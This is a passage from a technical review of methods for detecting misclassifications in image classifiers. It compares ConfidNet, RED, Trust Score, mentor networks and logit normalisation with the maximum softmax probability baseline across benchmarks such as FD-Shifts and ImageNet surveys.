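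The first experiments used five small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data, and three kinds of classifier: neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Jiang and colleagues used half of each dataset to fit the Trust Score and the other half to test it. They ranked the test predictions by each score and measured how many of the most trusted were correct and how many of the least trusted were wrong. The Trust Score did better than the classifier's own confidence on both measures. It also did better than a ratio of distances to the closest and second-closest class, which ignores the classifier's prediction.

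The Trust Score's advantage over the classifier's own confidence shrank as the classifier improved. When Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network for longer and longer on a small set of digits, the gap narrowed but did not close. On larger image sets, the Trust Score offered little or no improvement. The classifiers had accuracies of 99.07% on MNIST, 95.45% on photographed house numbers (SVHN), 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100, and Jiang and colleagues called the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". They measured distances between the networks' features rather than between raw pixels, and the choice of layer made little difference.

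Corbière and colleagues suggest that distances become less meaningful when each input has many features. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues got similar results when they compressed the features to 20 dimensions. A well-trained network may also already arrange its last features by class, in which case an input's nearest neighbours would mostly give the same information as the softmax outputs.

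### ConfidNet and the true-class probability

Corbière and colleagues' ConfidNet follows the recipe but trains the second model to predict the true-class probability instead of the correctness label. The true-class probability is the softmax output for the class that the input belongs to. It equals MSP when the prediction is correct and is lower than MSP when the prediction is wrong, because another class then has the largest output. In the earlier example with outputs of 0.705 for "cat", 0.260 for "dog" and 0.035 for "fox", the true-class probability is 0.705 if the photograph shows a cat and 0.260 if it shows a dog.

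Two thresholds follow from the fact that the $K$ outputs sum to one:

- If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the other classes together have less than 1/2. None of them can have a larger output, so the prediction is certainly correct.
- If it is below $1/K$, some other class must have more than $1/K$, since otherwise the outputs would sum to less than one. The true class is not the largest, so the prediction is certainly wrong.

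When the true-class probability is between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes, the prediction may be correct or wrong. For example, with three classes and a true-class probability of 0.40, the prediction is correct if the other outputs are 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if they are 0.50 and 0.10. With two classes, the uncertain range is the single value 1/2. With 100 classes it runs from 0.01 to 0.5, although Corbière and colleagues observed very little overlap between correct and wrong predictions in practice.

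MSP has no such upper threshold, since an error can have an MSP of 0.99. However, computing the true-class probability requires the true label, and anyone who has the label already knows whether the prediction is correct, so the clean separation is not evidence that the method works. ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from the input alone, and the guarantees do not apply to its estimates.

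One can work out what a perfect estimate would be. ConfidNet minimises the squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is the average of the target. If $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability that the input belongs to class $k$, as before, this average is

$$E[\text{true-class probability} \mid x] = \sum_k \eta_k(x)\,p_k(x)$$

If the softmax outputs are exact, this becomes the sum of their squares, which the first form of DOCTOR uses and which, as shown earlier, can rank predictions worse than MSP does. A model that learned the correctness label perfectly would estimate the ideal score, $\eta_{\hat y}(x)$, the chance that the prediction is correct. With unlimited data, the correctness label is therefore the better target.

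The argument for using the true-class probability as the training target must be that data are limited, and *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* defends it on that basis. When there are few errors, a graded target provides more information than a binary correctness label. Two correct training predictions with true-class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55 have the same correctness label, but the probabilities show that the second came close to being an error. ConfidNet can thus learn something about doubtful inputs even from a training set with almost no errors.

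#### How ConfidNet learns

Corbière and colleagues first train the classifier and freeze it. They then attach ConfidNet to the classifier's second-to-last layer and train it on the training set. ConfidNet has five layers and outputs a single number between 0 and 1. Next, they copy the classifier's feature-extracting layers and adjust the copy to predict confidence, which leaves the original classifier's predictions unchanged. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not change its performance.

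Six tests compared ConfidNet with MSP, the Trust Score and the entropy of averaged Monte Carlo dropout outputs. Five used image classifiers. The sixth, CamVid, used a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a road scene, so each pixel counts as one prediction. All values are percentages.

| Dataset and classifier | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR for errors, MSP | Same, dropout | Same, Trust Score | Same, ConfidNet |
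|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain network | 97.13 | 97.83 | 37.70 | 38.22 | 52.18 | 57.37 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.63 | 98.82 | 35.05 | 38.50 | 35.88 | 45.89 |
| SVHN | 93.20 | 93.44 | 48.18 | 43.87 | 43.32 | 50.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.53 | 92.12 | 45.36 | 46.40 | 38.10 | 49.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.67 | 86.28 | 71.99 | 72.59 | 66.82 | 73.68 |
| CamVid | 84.42 | 85.02 | 48.53 | 49.35 | 20.42 | 50.51 |

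ConfidNet has the best value in every row on both measures, but its AUROC is only 0.2 to 0.7 points above that of MSP. The gains in AUPR for errors are larger, especially on MNIST, where errors are rare and a few correct predictions among the first flagged can lower precision a lot. With correct predictions as the positive class, however, dropout had a slightly higher AUPR than ConfidNet on both CIFAR sets. The Trust Score did poorly on CamVid partly because computing limits meant Corbière and colleagues could only use a small sample of pixels.

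#### Where the gain came from

Further tests separate the effect of adding a second model from the effect of the new target. On CIFAR-10, a version of ConfidNet trained to predict the correctness label had an AUPR for errors of 47.95%, compared with 45.36% for MSP and 49.94% for the full method, so more than half of the gain came from training a second model. On CamVid, the version with correctness labels scored 48.96%, compared with 48.53% for MSP and 50.51% for the full method, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the new target.

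Adjusting the copied layers also helped, raising AUPR for errors on CIFAR-100 from 72.68% (only 0.7 points above MSP) to 73.68%.

Corbière and colleagues also trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data, which should have given it more representative errors. Performance generally fell.

| Dataset and classifier | MSP | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain network | 37.70 | 57.34 | 33.41 |
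| MNIST, convolutional | 35.05 | 43.94 | 34.22 |
| SVHN | 48.18 | 50.72 | 47.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.99 | 73.68 | 73.85 |

The values are again AUPR for errors. In the first three rows, the held-out version scores below MSP, though this comparison is rough because setting images aside can also change the classifier. The number of errors explains much of the pattern. On MNIST, the held-out tenth contained few errors. On CIFAR-100, where a third of the held-out predictions were wrong, training the error predictor on the held-out tenth worked slightly better than training it on the classifier's training set.

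### RED: correcting the baseline

If errors are scarce, a second model trained from scratch may predict them worse than MSP does. Qiu and Miikkulainen's method, RED (Residual-based Error Detection), avoids this by learning only a correction to MSP. For each labelled example, it computes the residual, which is the correctness label minus MSP. If MSP is 0.95, the residual is 0.05 for a correct prediction and −0.95 for a wrong one.

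A Gaussian process then predicts the residual for a new input. It is a statistical model that combines the values seen at earlier examples, giving most weight to those that resemble the new one, and reports how uncertain the result is. RED measures resemblance with the sum of two functions, one comparing the raw inputs and the other comparing all the softmax outputs. If $r$ lists the residuals of the examples, the predicted residual and the confidence score for a new input are

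$$\hat r = k^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} r, \qquad \text{score} = \text{MSP} + \hat r$$

Here $k$ holds the similarities between the new input and each example, $K$ holds the similarities between the examples, $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the residuals and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose MSP is 0.95 for the new input and about the same for the most similar examples, half of which the classifier got wrong. Their residuals average about −0.45, so the score falls to about 0.50. If no example is similar to the new input, $\hat r$ is close to zero and the score stays close to MSP.

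Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 UCI datasets, splitting each at random into training and test data ten times. On every dataset they ranked eight methods from 1 (best) to 8. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR images with three larger classifiers, retraining each ten times. The table gives the mean ranks for the UCI datasets and, for the images, the average precision for errors in percent. It leaves out two older methods that ranked below MSP. Introspection-Net is another separately trained network, which predicts correctness from the classifier's logits.

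| Method | UCI rank, average precision | UCI rank, AUROC | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, wide residual network | CIFAR-100, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 1.39 | 1.65 | 49.88 | 52.51 | 73.40 |
| MSP | 2.93 | 2.80 | 47.09 | 48.76 | 71.78 |
| Entropy | 3.47 | 3.26 | 47.91 | 48.12 | 72.95 |
| Trust Score | 3.92 | 3.76 | 48.76 | 51.15 | 72.63 |
| Introspection-Net | 5.34 | 5.71 | 42.11 | 40.52 | 69.73 |
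| ConfidNet | 6.13 | 5.97 | 45.80 | 48.34 | 72.12 |

RED ranked first throughout. MSP had the second-best mean rank on the UCI datasets, ahead of the Trust Score and well ahead of both second networks. An ordinary Gaussian process, one of the two methods omitted from the table, ranked worst for average precision. Much of RED's success therefore probably comes from starting with MSP.

In average precision, RED was significantly better than MSP on 87 datasets, not significantly different on 35, and worse on none. In AUROC, it was significantly better on 61, not significantly different on 60, and worse on one. These counts somewhat overstate the number of significant differences, because a difference had to be significant in only one of two statistical tests, and both tests treat the ten splits of a dataset as independent even though they share many examples. But if RED were no better than MSP,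 one would expect about as many significant losses as wins, and there was only one loss across the two metrics.

The image results contradict those of Corbière and colleagues. The Trust Score now beats MSP on all three classifiers, while ConfidNet loses to MSP on both CIFAR-10 classifiers. This is probably because Qiu and Miikkulainen gave every method the logits as input. The Trust Score works better with ten or a hundred logits than with the larger set of features it had before. ConfidNet was designed to read the second-to-last layer and adjust a copy of the earlier ones, so this did not test it in its original form. Jaeger and colleagues later re-tested ConfidNet under more uniform conditions.

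RED's uncertainty estimate also helped to detect foreign inputs, which is a different task. Like any separately trained error predictor, RED cannot learn to predict errors if the classifier makes none on the labelled data. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest reserving some data that include at least one error.

### Labels and tuning in the early comparisons

The tests of the Trust Score, ConfidNet and RED on image classifiers judged each set of scores on the same fixed classifier. This is an important strength, because no method could gain by changing which errors there were to find. The methods differ more in their use of labelled data. ConfidNet and the Trust Score can work with the classifier's training set alone. RED also learned from the validation data, labelled examples that developers use to monitor training. MSP used no labels beyond those that trained the classifier.

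The same labels could have been used to tune the baseline, for instance by choosing a temperature or choosing between MSP and entropy. None of the three papers tuned the temperature. Corbière and colleagues argued that temperature scaling does not affect the ranking of predictions, and Qiu and Miikkulainen argued that calibration generally preserves it. Jiang and colleagues qualified the claim with "at least in the binary case". With three or more classes, as shown earlier, changing the temperature can reorder predictions.

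It is not clear how much this would have changed the results. On CIFAR-100, switching from MSP to entropy raised average precision by 1.17 points, most of RED's gain of 1.62. On the wide residual network for CIFAR-10, the same switch lowered it slightly, while RED raised it by 3.75 points. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling left excess AURC nearly unchanged on CIFAR-100, which also suggests that tuning would not close every gap.

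### Mentor networks and several sources of error

The predictors described so far take some part of the classifier's computation as input. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, first released in 2024, Han and Zhang (2025) instead gave the predictor only the image. Their predictor, the "mentor", is a full image network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It learns to predict whether another classifier, the "mentee", whose weights stay fixed, will classify an image correctly.

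The mentor has two outputs. One learns to imitate the mentee's probabilities for all the classes, and the other learns to predict the correctness label. The loss mostly weights imitation early in training, then shifts towards the correctness label. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, removing imitation lowered the mentors' accuracy from 64.9% to 59.3%.

Han and Zhang deal with the shortage of errors in two ways. They train mentors on 70% of the mentee's evaluation images, which the mentee was not trained on, and test them on the remaining 30%. They also create errors by altering these images with four ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, and four adversarial attacks, which compute tiny pixel changes to push the mentee towards a wrong answer. Each training batch contains equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions.

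Mentors trained on attacked images predicted errors best, even when the test covered all nine kinds of image. Weak attacks were more useful for training than strong ones. With one attack on CIFAR-10, a mentor trained on the weakest changes reached 74.3% accuracy, while one trained on the strongest reached 49.7%, about chance. Han and Zhang's explanation is that weakly altered images lie closer to the decision boundary, where the mentee's prediction switches from one class to another. It may also matter that a strong attack fools the mentee on almost every image, which leaves the mentor few correct predictions to learn from.

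The best design, SuperMentor, is a vision transformer trained on images from this one weak attack. Han and Zhang compared it with MSP at fixed thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They averaged the accuracy on correct predictions and the accuracy on errors, so random guessing scores 50%. The table shows ImageNet results for two mentees, with the MSP threshold at 0.7.

| Test images | ResNet-50: MSP | ResNet-50: SuperMentor | Transformer: MSP | Transformer: SuperMentor |
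|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.5 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 70.9 |
| Corrupted, mean of four kinds | 73.2 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 65.9 |
| Attacked, mean of four kinds | 56.1 | 71.6 | 49.1 | 74.0 |
| Reported overall average | 65.1 | 70.4 | 63.1 | 70.0 |

SuperMentor has the higher overall average only because of the attacked images. MSP did better on unaltered images and on every kind of corruption, for both mentees, without any training. The overall averages match a weighting in which the unaltered images count as one of 25 test sets and the attacked images as 12. These results favour MSP for ordinary errors, but a user who expects deliberate attacks has a reason to prefer SuperMentor, since attacks can give a wrong class high probability.

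On images of colorectal tissue, SuperMentor seemed to beat MSP on ordinary errors, scoring 88.5% on unaltered images. MSP scored 53.0% at a threshold of 0.5, 62.8% at 0.7 and 72.5% at 0.9, the highest threshold tried. The best threshold may well be above 0.9, so the size of SuperMentor's lead is unknown. Choosing the threshold on the labelled images that trained the mentor would have made the comparison fairer.

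A mentor trained on one mentee's errors predicted another mentee's errors almost as well. This may be because the two mentees often fail on the same images. In the ImageNet test set, the transformer misclassified 2,786 unaltered images, and the ResNet-50 also misclassified 2,225 of them. A mentor that only recognised difficult images would therefore transfer well without having learned much about either mentee.

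### Boosted trees and an arbitrary threshold

More recently, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) returned to the softmax outputs in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*. They trained boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the ones before, to predict from all the class probabilities whether a ResNet-50 is wrong. The detector is the first stage of a system that then tries to repair serious errors, such as calling a malignant lesion benign. They tested it on pet breeds, skin lesions and prostate tissue.

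They compared the trees with MSP, which flagged every prediction whose confidence was below the mean. The paper reports precision and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One can use these two figures to calculate the approximate share of errors that each method caught.

| Dataset | Predictions that are wrong | Precision, trees | Precision, MSP | Errors caught, trees | Errors caught, MSP |
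|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 23% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 28% | 76% |
| Skin lesions | 21% | 0.67 | 0.45 | 39% | 72% |
| Prostate tissue | 32% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 10% | 54% |

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates emphasise that the trees had higher precision than MSP, which matters because their system may change the predictions it flags. But of the 18,500 pet images, the trees flagged about 2,000 and MSP about 6,400. Lowering the MSP threshold until it also flagged 2,000 would probably raise its precision, because the least confident predictions are usually wrong more often. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the trees rank errors better than MSP.

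The trees were also trained on the ResNet's own training images, where errors are usually rarer and probabilities higher than on new images. This may be why they caught so few errors. A fairer test would have compared the precision of both methods at the same number of flagged images, and required no additional labels.

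## Benchmarks across many classifiers and datasets

The early tests of ConfidNet against the predicted-class probability (MSP) gave conflicting results. They compared only a few scores, on data from the same source as the training data. Larger benchmarks have since covered more scores and datasets, including images that differ from the training data. Two surveys have also measured how well MSP works in large collections of trained networks.

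### The design of FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare scores from four research fields on the same tasks. Three of its six datasets, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contain small images. The other three are closer to practical use. iWildCam contains animal photographs from automatic cameras, BREEDS sorts ImageNet photographs into 13 broad categories, and CAMELYON contains images of small tissue sections that may show cancer.

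The benchmark has four kinds of test:

- In the ordinary test, the images come from the same source as the training data.
- Under sub-class shift, the classes are familiar but the images show a new variety of them, such as unseen breeds of animal or tissue from another hospital.
- Corruption tests apply 15 kinds of damage, each at five intensities, to the CIFAR images.
- In new-class tests, the classifier also receives images of classes it never learned. These can resemble the training images, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives CIFAR-100 photographs, or come from a quite different collection.

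For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the wrong predictions on ordinary images, so the only errors left are the predictions on unknown classes.

The study tested 12 scores on convolutional networks, including MSP, entropy and the maximum logit, both from a single pass and averaged over 50 dropout passes. It also tested ConfidNet, the abstention score of DeepGamblers, and DeVries and Taylor's (2018) learned confidence score. It added the Mahalanobis distance for a second classifier, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. This distance measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes, allowing for correlations between features.

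Results are averaged over five training runs, except for CAMELYON, which had ten because its results varied a lot, and the convolutional networks on BREEDS, which had two. The benchmark used 1,000 validation images to choose, for each single-pass score, whether to train the network with dropout. As a result, two scores are sometimes computed from different networks, which make different errors.

### What beat the baseline, and where

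The table gives AURC × 1000 for some of the scores on the convolutional networks. Lower is better.

| Test | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 90.2 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
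| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 6.38 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 5.49 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| BREEDS, sub-class shift | 175 | 173 | 176 | 185 | 188 |
| CAMELYON, sub-class shift | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 143 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images | 226 | 226 | 224 | 243 | 221 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat the two softmax baselines, the plain MSP and its dropout average, across the whole range of tests. ConfidNet does beat the plain MSP on three of the six ordinary tests, but it loses on the other three. Its gains on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are small, and its AURC on iWildCam is more than twice that of the plain MSP.

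ConfidNet's result on iWildCam comes from ranking its predictions badly, as the two classifiers were almost equally accurate. Its AUROC there was 70.8%, compared with 89.1% for MSP. Short training does not seem to be the cause, since Jaeger and colleagues trained ConfidNet for eight passes through the iWildCam data, and four passes were enough for its good result on CAMELYON.

The best results on BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and SVHN came from training the classifier with the DeepGamblers loss but using the dropout-averaged MSP as the confidence score instead of the abstention score. On BREEDS this lowered AURC from 7.79 to 7.05. Training with the DeepGamblers loss therefore helped even on datasets where the abstention score did not.

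Methods designed to detect foreign inputs were most useful when the images came from an entirely different dataset. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the maximum logit had an AURC of 191 and MSP 198. Over half of the test images belonged to unknown classes, so even a perfect ranking would have scored about 184. The maximum logit therefore roughly halved MSP's excess over the lowest possible score.

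On the vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance showed the same trade-off more strongly. Its AURC was better than that of MSP when a CIFAR-100 classifier also received CIFAR-10 images (219 against 238), but worse on ordinary CIFAR-100 images (21.4 against 14.2) and on unseen sub-classes (158 against 70.0). The paper's text reports that Mahalanobis distance did best on similar-looking new classes only for SVHN, but the paper's table also ranks it first in both tests that mix the CIFAR datasets.

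### A better AUROC with a worse AURC

Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet detects errors better than dropout averaging. FD-Shifts finds the same for AUROC on both CIFAR datasets, but the opposite for AURC. The last row below is approximate because it comes from putting the average accuracy and AUROC into the formula for AUGRC given earlier.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, ConfidNet | CIFAR-10, dropout average | CIFAR-100, ConfidNet | CIFAR-100, dropout average |
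|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 94.3 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| AUROC (%) | 94.2 | 94.1 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| AURC × 1000 | 5.32 | 5.23 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| AUGRC × 1000 | 4.74 | 4.58 | 57.4 | 53.1 |

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked its classifier's errors better than dropout averaging did, but its classifier made about 200 more errors on the 9,000 test images. Dropout averaging changes the predicted class of some images, and it corrected more predictions than it made wrong. A user who wants few undetected errors is better off with the dropout average on these data. AUGRC and AURC lead to the same choice.

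Judging by Jaeger and colleagues' settings, the higher accuracy seems to come from averaging the 50 passes, although they attribute it to the effect of dropout on training. ConfidNet's CIFAR-100 classifier also trained with dropout and reached 73.3%, while a network trained without it reached 75.1%. Training with dropout seems to have lowered accuracy, and the averaging more than made up for the loss.

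### Rankings under AUGRC

Rankings changed on most datasets when Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC. The published FD-Shifts averages for ordinary CIFAR-10 images show how this could happen. The AUGRC values again come from the formula.

| Score | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC × 1000 | AUGRC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVries and Taylor | 94.7 | 93.7 | 5.22 | 4.57 |
| MSP averaged over dropout | 94.5 | 94.1 | 5.23 | 4.58 |
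| ConfidNet | 94.3 | 94.2 | 5.32 | 4.74 |
| DeepGamblers | 95.0 | 93.4 | 5.39 | 4.39 |
| MSP | 94.3 | 93.7 | 5.62 | 5.01 |

DeepGamblers moves from fourth to first in this list because AUGRC gives less weight to its few confident errors. Its AUROC is the lowest of the five, but it ranks first because its classifier is the most accurate.

The main finding of FD-Shifts does not depend on AURC's weighting. The same calculation for iWildCam gives 42.7 for the dropout-averaged MSP and 66.6 for DeepGamblers. Softmax scores also still rank first on BREEDS and CIFAR-100. On CAMELYON and SVHN, the leading values are too close to rank using rounded averages.

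### Medical images and a change of hospital

CAMELYON is the clearest exception to the baseline's success. On tissue from the training hospitals, ConfidNet had an AUROC of 95.6%, compared with 89.2% for MSP, and both classifiers had an accuracy of 94.0%. ConfidNet's better AURC here reflects better error prediction.

On tissue from another hospital, accuracy fell to 73.9% and ConfidNet lost most of its advantage, with an AUROC of 73.6% against 71.2%. DeepGamblers had the lowest AURC on the familiar tissue, 4.08, but its AURC on the new tissue was 218, far worse than MSP's 143. A hospital that chose the method with the lowest AURC on its own images would therefore have picked one that did badly on the other hospital's images.

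The vision transformer's results are a similar reason for caution about dropout averaging. The transformer classified 99.6% of the familiar tissue correctly both with and without it. At the other hospital, accuracy was 60.5% with dropout averaging and 83.4% without, and AURC was 304 with it and 62.5 without. Dropout may not be the cause, because Jaeger and colleagues had used validation images to choose the learning rate, and the rate they chose for the dropout network was three times as high. Those images came from the familiar source, where nearly every setting worked well, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem.

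*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark devoted entirely to medical images. Jaeger and colleagues list it among the studies that judge scores only by AUROC or similar ranking measures, and object that this practice leaves out methods that alter the classifier. The CAMELYON results also support testing on images from a hospital that contributed no data to training or tuning.

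### When probabilities round to 1

While running FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space, and MSP ranked predictions much worse. Rounding caused the drop, and it also affects the usual 32-bit numbers when a network is very confident.

Suppose the predicted class has only one serious rival and its logit is 18 higher. The exact MSP is about 0.999999985. With a gap of 25, it is even closer to 1. Both values round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the two predictions become tied. This happens once the gap exceeds about 17, compared with about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and 37 in 64-bit.

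Ties affect AUROC because a tied pair counts as only half correct. Suppose the predicted-class probability rounds to 1 for 82% of correct predictions and for one error. With exact arithmetic, the error might rank below 80% of the correct predictions. After rounding, it ties with 82% of them, which counts as ranking below only 41%.

The vision transformer on CIFAR-10 comes close to this example.

| Number format | Share of predictions with rounding errors | AUROC (%) | AURC × 1000 |
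|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3 | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9 | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9 | 0.95 |

The classifier's predictions are the same in every row, with an accuracy of 98.8%. Changing from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raises AUROC by nine points, far more than ConfidNet gained over MSP in any of its original tests. On BREEDS, the transformer's AUROC rises from 88.9% to 94.4%. The convolutional network for CIFAR-10 was less confident, and its AUROC is 93.7% in both formats. A new score tested on a vision transformer can therefore seem much better than the baseline only because the baseline used 32-bit numbers.

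Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit before the softmax, as they did for their main results. Converting the probabilities afterwards is too late, since the differences are already gone. They also suggest dividing the logits by a temperature first, though this can itself reorder predictions. Another solution is to skip the probability and rank by its log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{\text{MSP}}{1-\text{MSP}} = z_{\hat y} - \ln\sum_{j\ne\hat y} e^{z_j}$$

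The right-hand side ranks samples in the same order as the exact MSP, and its values do not bunch up near 1. One should compute it directly from the logits.

### How much the baseline varies between networks

FD-Shifts tests many scores on a few networks. *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) applied mainly MSP to 523 published ImageNet classifiers. MSP's AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. In the network with the lowest AUROC, a randomly chosen error had higher confidence than a randomly chosen correct prediction almost a quarter of the time, about twice as often as in the network with the highest.

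The worst was EfficientNet-V2-XL, which is otherwise an excellent classifier. It has better overall accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, one of the smaller vision transformers. Yet the transformer's accuracy exceeds 95% whenever it answers fewer than half of the inputs, while EfficientNet-V2-XL cannot exceed 95% at any coverage. The best transformer in the survey reached 99% accuracy while answering 47% of the inputs. A user who needs very reliable answers to some of the inputs could therefore choose the wrong classifier by comparing overall accuracies.

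Larger or more accurate networks did not consistently rank their errors better, even within the same family. In the DLA family, AUROC improved with size and accuracy while calibration got worse. In the XCiT family, larger networks were better calibrated but had a lower AUROC.

Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in one training method. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, improved AUROC the most and almost always helped. It helped even when the imitated network ranked its own errors much worse, so the improvement did not come simply from copying a good ranking.

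They also found that Monte Carlo dropout consistently lowered AUROC, which seems to contradict FD-Shifts. But they scored the dropout passes by entropy and the single pass by MSP, so their comparison changed both the inference method and the score. Even without dropout, entropy is often worse than MSP on ImageNet, as the next survey shows. The AURC gains in FD-Shifts also came partly from higher accuracy, which AUROC does not measure.

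### Repairing the ranking from the logits

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, asked whether networks like EfficientNet-V2-XL lack information about their errors or whether MSP is just a poor way to extract it. They tested 84 ImageNet classifiers, including several that Galil and colleagues had singled out, without changing their predictions. For each network, they tuned confidence scores on 5,000 labelled images, tested them on another 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits.

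They suspected the problem was that small probabilities add up when there are many classes. For example, a hypothetical classifier might have 1,000 classes and receive two inputs, A and B. For input A, the top logit is 7.9 and the other 999 are 0, so no other class is close to the predicted one. For input B, the top logit is 9, one other class has 7.5, and the remaining 998 have 0.

| Score | Input A, no close rival | Input B, one close rival | More confident |
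|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.730 | 0.743 | B |
| MSP at temperature 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.953 | A |
| Maximum logit | 7.9 | 9 | B |
| Gap between the top two logits | 7.9 | 1.5 | A |
| Normalised maximum logit, $p = 4$ | 1.00 | 0.91 | A |

Input A has the lower MSP because 999 tiny probabilities add up to 27%. A temperature below 1 shrinks this tail, and the tail does not affect the gap between the top two logits.

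The last row shows the repair that Cattelan and Silva propose. They subtract the average logit $\bar z$ from every logit and divide the largest result by the overall size of the list:

$$\text{score} = \frac{z_{\hat y} - \bar z}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

This score does not depend on the overall scale of the logits, so doubling them all leaves it the same. Small values count less as the power $p$ increases, and hardly at all when $p$ is large. The score is close to 1 when one logit is much larger than the rest and lower when several are large.

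The scores were evaluated by normalised AURC (0 is perfect, 1 is random). The table compares EfficientNet-V2-XL with VGG16, an older and less accurate network. The last column gives the average improvement over MSP across all 84 networks.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| MSP, temperature tuned for log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
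| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 | 0 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| Normalised maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

Normalisation removed 62% of the excess for EfficientNet-V2-XL. The network could then answer 55.3% of the inputs with an error rate of 2%, whereas with MSP its error rate never fell below 5%. The logits therefore already contained the information about errors. On VGG16, no score was noticeably better than MSP, and several were worse.

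The averages in the last column somewhat overstate the benefit because they count losses as zero. Improvements of 0.01 or less also count as zero. The justification is that a user can check each score on labelled images and return to MSP if it does not help. Someone who switched to the top-two gap without checking would sometimes get worse results, as with VGG16.

These results contradict the claim in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that temperature reorders very few inputs. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, tuning the temperature for AURC removed more than half of the excess without changing any predictions. Tuning it for log loss, the usual practice in calibration, gave little more than a third of that improvement.

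Of the 84 networks, 58 improved noticeably. After the repair, the most accurate networks also had the lowest AURC, with almost no exceptions, so the apparent trade-off between accuracy and useful confidence scores largely disappeared. The normalised maximum logit came close to its best result with fewer than 500 labelled images, less than one for every two classes.

The repair also worked on images unlike those used for tuning. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% on ordinary images to 58.9% on moderately corrupted ones. By rejecting doubtful inputs, it could return to 80.8% accuracy while answering 52.3% of the corrupted images using MSP, or 58.6% using the normalised maximum logit.

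### Why some networks need repair

Both surveys suggest that poor rankings are associated more with underconfidence than with overconfidence. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling mostly raised AUROC in networks that needed a temperature below 1, which makes predictions more confident, and tended to lower it in networks that needed a temperature above 1. Cattelan and Silva found that networks with very confident predictions usually had good rankings already, while those with more evenly spread probabilities could improve the most.

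Cattelan and Silva suspect that two common training techniques harm error prediction. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the true class with, say, 90%, and spreads the rest over all classes. Mixup blends two images and trains the network to divide its probability between their labels. Both discourage confident outputs, and label smoothing directly rewards the network for giving some probability to every class, as in the example above. Cattelan and Silva did not test either technique themselves, but they cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2022) in which both made error prediction worse.

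A survey of published networks cannot show why some rank their errors badly, because the networks differ in many ways at once. A modern network may combine label smoothing, mixup, a new architecture and longer training, and any of these could be responsible. Networks from one family often share the same combination, so adding more of them provides little new evidence. The repair shows that the logits contained a better ranking than MSP, but it does not identify what spoiled the probabilities.

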